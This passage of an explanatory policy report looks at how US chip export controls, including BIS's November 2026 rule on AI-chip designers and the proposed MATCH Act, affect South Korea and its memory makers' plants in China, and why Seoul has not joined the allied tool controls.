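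The last two were the fast routes for small designers without that status. These designers mainly had to show that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors, the tiny switches that do its calculations. For chips without HBM, the limit is due to rise to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029, according to ArentFox Schiff.

The November rule closes both fast routes to designers that are based in the five added countries or have their ultimate parent there. It also closes them to designers tied to China, Russia and other countries of concern, according to 이 (2026), *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*. BIS wants to stop Chinese companies from setting up designers in Southeast Asia and ordering AI chips from Korean or Taiwanese foundries in pieces small enough to pass the transistor test. Six of the 24 packaging firms on the approved list are Korean: Samsung, Doosan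 Tesna, LB Semicon, Nepes, SFA Semicon and Steco.

For example, a small Singaporean company might order a 14-nanometer networking chip with 5 billion transistors from Samsung. Before the rule took effect on November 19, Samsung or Nepes could package the chip, confirm the transistor count and ship it without a license. Now the Singaporean company has to be an approved or authorized designer, or Samsung has to apply for a license, even though nobody would use the chip to train an AI model.

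The damage will probably be modest, since the rule leaves the fast routes open for designers in Korea, the United States and most other allied countries. Samsung's foundry may be hurt more than that suggests, because it is trying to win customers from the Taiwanese market leader TSMC, and extra paperwork for small customers makes that harder. But TSMC faces the same restriction, so the rule should not cause Samsung to lose those customers' orders to TSMC. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until January 19, 2027.

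## Why has Seoul not joined the allied controls, and what does it do instead?

Samsung and SK hynix follow the US chip controls because US law covers their tools and products, not because Korean law requires it. The South Korean government has not copied the US restrictions on chipmaking tools for China. Instead, it asks Washington to grant Korean companies exceptions, and it uses its own law mainly to stop Korean technology from leaking abroad.

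### The 2023 understanding

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan never published what they agreed in January 2023, but the rules that followed give a good idea of it. In July 2023 Japan began requiring licenses to export 23 types of chipmaking equipment, including machines for cleaning, etching and lithography. In September the Netherlands began requiring them for certain deposition tools and for ASML's more advanced immersion lithography machines, the best available after EUV machines.

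Washington needed the Netherlands and Japan because their companies could have taken the Chinese orders that American toolmakers had to refuse. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, and Japan's Nikon is its only established rival in immersion machines. Japan's Tokyo Electron competes directly with Applied Materials and Lam Research in etching and deposition. South Korea's toolmakers, such as Semes, Wonik IPS and Jusung Engineering, are much smaller, and none sells a comparable lithography machine.

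There is no good public evidence that Washington asked Seoul to join the controls in January 2023. Washington was then treating South Korea mainly as the home of two companies with plants to protect, and it had given those plants their one-year reprieve in October 2022.

### What Washington asked for in 2024

Bloomberg reported in April 2024 that the United States had asked South Korea to restrict exports to China of equipment and technology for making advanced logic and memory chips. The thresholds Bloomberg described were close to those in the US rule of October 2022. US officials hoped for an agreement before the G7 summit that June, but the two countries did not reach one in time.

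Cheong Inkyo, then South Korea's trade minister, said later in 2024 that Washington should offer incentives if it wanted allies to join the controls. His position was reasonable, because Seoul would have given up sales and risked Chinese retaliation for very little in return. Seoul most wanted permission for Samsung and SK hynix to equip their plants in China, and the companies already had that with no expiry date. Washington's bargaining position improved in 2025, when it replaced that permission with annual licenses.

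### The Micron episode

The United States had already asked Seoul for a different kind of help in 2023. That March, China's internet regulator opened a security review of Micron. In April the Financial Times reported that the White House had asked South Korea to urge Samsung and SK hynix not to fill the gap if China banned Micron's chips. On May 21 the regulator told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying Micron's chips.

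South Korea's vice industry minister, Jang Young-jin, responded that the companies would decide for themselves. Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House of Representatives' committee on China, wanted the Commerce Department to make sure Korean companies did not use their US approvals to replace Micron's sales. Beijing was also courting Seoul. When the two countries' trade ministers met that week, China reported that they had agreed to cooperate more on chip supply chains, while South Korea did not mention chips in its account.

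Seoul's answer avoided a public refusal and was close to the legal position. Korean export law controls goods for security reasons, and it would have been hard to use it to ban sales of ordinary memory to Chinese server makers so that Micron, an American rival, could keep its market share. It remains unclear how much of Micron's lost business went to the Korean companies. Memory was in oversupply in 2023, so Chinese buyers had little trouble finding other sellers.

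### South Korea's export control law

South Korea's Foreign Trade Act requires a permit to export "strategic items". The industry ministry publishes the list, which follows those of the Wassenaar Arrangement and other international control groups. The ministry can also require a "situational" permit for unlisted goods if the buyer might use them for weapons.

That means Wassenaar's deadlock also holds up additions to Seoul's control list. Several allies got around the deadlock by adopting their own controls on quantum computers and certain advanced chip technologies. When BIS issued the US controls in September 2024, it waived the license requirement for countries with equivalent controls. Japan, Britain and Canada were among the first countries to qualify, but South Korea was not. It is unclear how many of the items Seoul has since added to its own list.

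The law is probably not the main obstacle, though. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Seoul used situational permits to restrict exports to Russia and Belarus, and by late 2024 these covered more than 1,400 types of goods, many of them outside the Wassenaar lists. Washington had at first left South Korea off the list of countries exempt from its foreign direct product rule for Russia, but added it about a week later, after Seoul promised comparable controls.

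The Dutch and Japanese rules of 2023 are evidence that both governments can control goods beyond the Wassenaar lists, although *New Momentum, Old Problems*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that they cannot. South Korea's controls on exports to Russia are evidence that it can do so too when it wants to.

Seoul is stricter about its own technology. A separate law restricts the transfer abroad of "national core technologies", which include advanced memory manufacturing. In December 2025 prosecutors indicted ten people, including former Samsung employees, over the leak of Samsung's DRAM technology to CXMT. The law's purpose is largely commercial, but such cases also serve the American aim of slowing CXMT.

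### The December 2024 rule on foreign-made tools

Along with its HBM controls, BIS issued a foreign direct product rule in December 2024 that covers certain chipmaking tools made abroad with US technology. It exempted exports from 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, but not South Korea. The exempt countries also include Iceland and Luxembourg, neither of which is a significant toolmaker, so BIS probably exempted close partners by default and chose to leave South Korea out.

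A Japanese company therefore needs approval only from Tokyo to ship a covered deposition machine to a Chinese chipmaker, while a Korean company with a similar machine needs a license from Washington, whatever Seoul decides. The damage was limited at first because, according to the Korean industry ministry, the rule covered advanced equipment that only a few Korean companies made.

The exemption list has apparently not changed. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, written after April 2026, noted that the US had not substantively updated its controls on chips and chipmaking equipment since December 2024. BIS's November 2026 rule mainly concerned AI chips.

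### What the MATCH Act would ask of South Korea

Congress is now trying to turn alignment into a deadline. Senators Pete Ricketts and Andy Kim announced the MATCH Act in April 2026 to stop China from buying tools it cannot build itself, whether from the United States or its partners, according to Office of Senator Ricketts' *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026). The most detailed version is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). It would work as follows:

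1. Within 90 days, US agencies list the "chokepoint" tools that China cannot match and the "key facilities" in China that make advanced chips.
2. US diplomats meanwhile ask every "allied supplier country" to adopt two sets of controls. One presumes denial for chokepoint tools going anywhere in China. The other presumes denial for almost any item going to a key facility and requires a license for servicing there.
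3. By day 240, the agencies certify that all these countries have complied or give Congress a list of those that have not. They can extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days.
4. The Commerce Department then imposes the missing controls itself on goods from the countries that held out. It can lift them if a country aligns later, and must restore them if that country weakens its rules.

The act would expire after five years.

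The bill does not mention South Korea, but the country very likely counts as an allied supplier. The definition covers any country, other than the countries of concern, that produces chokepoint tools, which include components and every machine under certain entries of the US control list. South Korea would qualify if a single Korean company made one listed tool or part.

If Seoul held out, Washington would claim authority over Korean tools that contain any controlled American content, or even a chip made using American technology. This would affect Korean toolmakers less than Dutch and Japanese ones, because the 2024 rule already covers some Korean exports. If Seoul adopted matching controls, Washington could lift those it had imposed under the bill, which would benefit Korean toolmakers by letting them deal more with their own government. But Seoul would have to refuse most of the same sales,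 and Beijing would hold it responsible.

### Would the exemption protect the Korean plants?

The bill treats foreign-owned plants in China separately if they exist on the day it becomes law. The U.S. House of Representatives version does not count them as key facilities, so the near-total ban on supplying key facilities and the license requirement for servicing there would not apply to the plants in Xi'an, Wuxi or Dalian.

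The countrywide controls on chokepoint tools cover exports, reexports, transfers within China and servicing, but the exemption for foreign-owned plants mentions only "exports". Nam pointed out that this leaves it unclear whether servicing is exempt. Read literally, the exemption does not cover servicing, so an engineer would need a license to adjust an ASML machine in Wuxi.

How much that matters depends on the licensing policy. The House text requires a license for servicing but sets no presumption of denial. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would extend the policy of denial to servicing, which could eventually stop production at a plant the bill is supposed to spare. This difference is large for the Korean companies, although ChinaTalk calls the two versions identical in substance.

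The word "exports" could also cause a problem, because the House bill uses the definition in existing US law, which excludes reexports. Read strictly, the exemption would cover an etching tool sent to Wuxi from California but not the same tool sent from Icheon, or a Tokyo Electron machine sent from Japan. Congress probably does not intend this, since the bill elsewhere uses "exported" for equipment sent from allied countries. Samsung and SK hynix would still be safer if the exemption explicitly covered such shipments.

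New equipment in unused space seems to qualify for the exemption, which depends on when the plant was built and who owns and operates it, and sets no limit on capacity or technology. Samsung could therefore fill the empty cleanroom at Xi'an. Dalian's second building probably qualifies too, although an official could argue that a mostly empty building is not yet a manufacturing facility. A plant built after the act would not qualify, and an existing one would lose its exemption if a Chinese company bought it.

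None of this would have given Solidigm its Dalian licenses. The exemption limits only the new controls that the bill orders and leaves BIS's present license requirement in place. The Senate version states that it does not diminish the Commerce Department's authority over exports. The exemption would help the Korean companies mainly because the Dutch and Japanese governments would not have to start refusing them machines.

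The act is not yet law. In July 2026 Senate leaders planned to add it to the annual defense bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a report reposted by the Office of Senator Banks. On December 3 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding it and two related bills, according to Politico, as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

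*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), drawing on Bloomberg, reported that Scott's approval was the last one needed. The compromise gives allies 150 days, as in the Senate version, and requires US permission to service restricted tools in China instead of banning such servicing. Congress aims to vote before its holiday recess, according to *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026). By December 5 negotiators had not released the final text, so the wording of the plant exemption was still open.

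### China's pressure on Seoul

China has punished South Korean companies for their government's security choices before. After Seoul agreed in 2016 to host an American missile defense system, China restricted group tours and Korean entertainment. It also closed many of the Chinese supermarkets run by the Lotte group, which had provided the land for the system. In October 2025 China imposed sanctions on five American subsidiaries of the shipbuilder Hanwha Ocean, accusing them of assisting a US investigation into Chinese shipping. China suspended the sanctions a month later, after a truce with Washington.

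Beijing also exerts pressure through supply chains. Reuters, citing the Korea Economic Daily, reported in April 2025 that China had asked Korean companies not to sell products containing Chinese rare earths to American defense firms. The request was a Chinese counterpart to the US foreign direct product rule. In April 2026 China issued regulations that combine its export controls and anti-sanctions measures in one framework. CSIS expects Beijing to use them faster if Congress passes the MATCH Act.

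So far in the chip dispute, China has tried to persuade South Korea more than punish it. When President Lee Jae Myung visited Beijing in January 2026, Xi Jinping urged South Korea to make the right strategic choices. In July the Chinese embassy in Washington said that "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains served no one's interest (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). After SK hynix's troubles over Dalian became public in November, the state-run Global Times urged Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure (Lee, 2026, *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*). The stalled licenses made that argument easier for Beijing to make, because Washington was holding up an investment it had wanted.

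### The Lee government's position

In Washington in August 2025, two months after taking office, President Lee said South Korea could no longer rely on the United States for security and China for business as it once had, because American policy had shifted toward containing China. Lee added that geography still obliged the country to manage its relations with Beijing.

In a joint fact sheet that November, the US and South Korea made a general promise to align more closely on economic security, but it did not commit Seoul to copying the US tool controls. The US was more specific on chip tariffs, promising South Korea terms no worse than those it might offer a comparably large chip supplier.

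The Trump administration is also threatening higher tariffs unless Samsung and SK hynix expand production in the United States, and the US Trade Representative has proposed additional duties of up to 25% on Korean products, according to Lee (2026), in *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire*. Agreeing to export controls might win Seoul some relief, but it has no assurance of that.

### Why Seoul has held back

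South Korea's exposure to China is the most convincing explanation for its absence from the allied controls. It acted quickly against Russia, where it had much less at stake, but has not done so against China, its largest trading partner. The plants add to this exposure because they depend on both governments. Washington can withhold tools, and Beijing controls the sites, permits and local customers. Korean controls on tools for China would not by themselves secure American licenses for the Xi'an plant, and they would give Beijing a reason to interfere with its operations.

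The small size of the Korean tool industry helps explain why Washington left South Korea out in 2023, but not why Seoul held back in 2024. If anything, a small industry makes joining cheaper, since fewer Korean companies would lose sales.

The Korean memory makers could also gain from the controls. *삼성·SK, 美 매치법에 中공장 부담···CXMT·YMTC 추격은 제동* (고, 2026) reports that the MATCH Act could burden Samsung and SK hynix's plants in China but also help the two companies keep their market position by slowing their Chinese rivals, CXMT and YMTC. CSIS warns that cutting off these rivals would push up memory prices during a shortage. Higher prices would hurt buyers but mostly benefit the Korean sellers. South Korea already gets much of this advantage from American, Dutch and Japanese restrictions, without having to defend controls of its own to Beijing.

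The critics' best argument is that American toolmakers cannot service machines at advanced Chinese plants, while ASML and Tokyo Electron can. ChinaTalk puts the revenue at stake at up to 25% of a company's income. The same reasoning applies to Korean parts and tools, even if the sums are smaller. South Korea benefits from slowing CXMT and prosecutes people for helping it, so it has a weak case for letting its own suppliers equip CXMT's plants. Seoul could stop them at modest commercial cost, and doing so would strengthen its claim to an exemption from the 2024 rule.

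But joining might not settle the matter. The Netherlands and Japan accepted controls in 2023 and received their exemption the following year. Congress now considers those controls too weak, and the House bill lists removing such exemptions as one way to enforce its deadline. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, has complained that allies should agree on export controls through consultation rather than have them imposed, 葉 reports. Given the Dutch and Japanese experience, conceding early looks to Seoul like a bad deal unless it comes with written protection for the plants.
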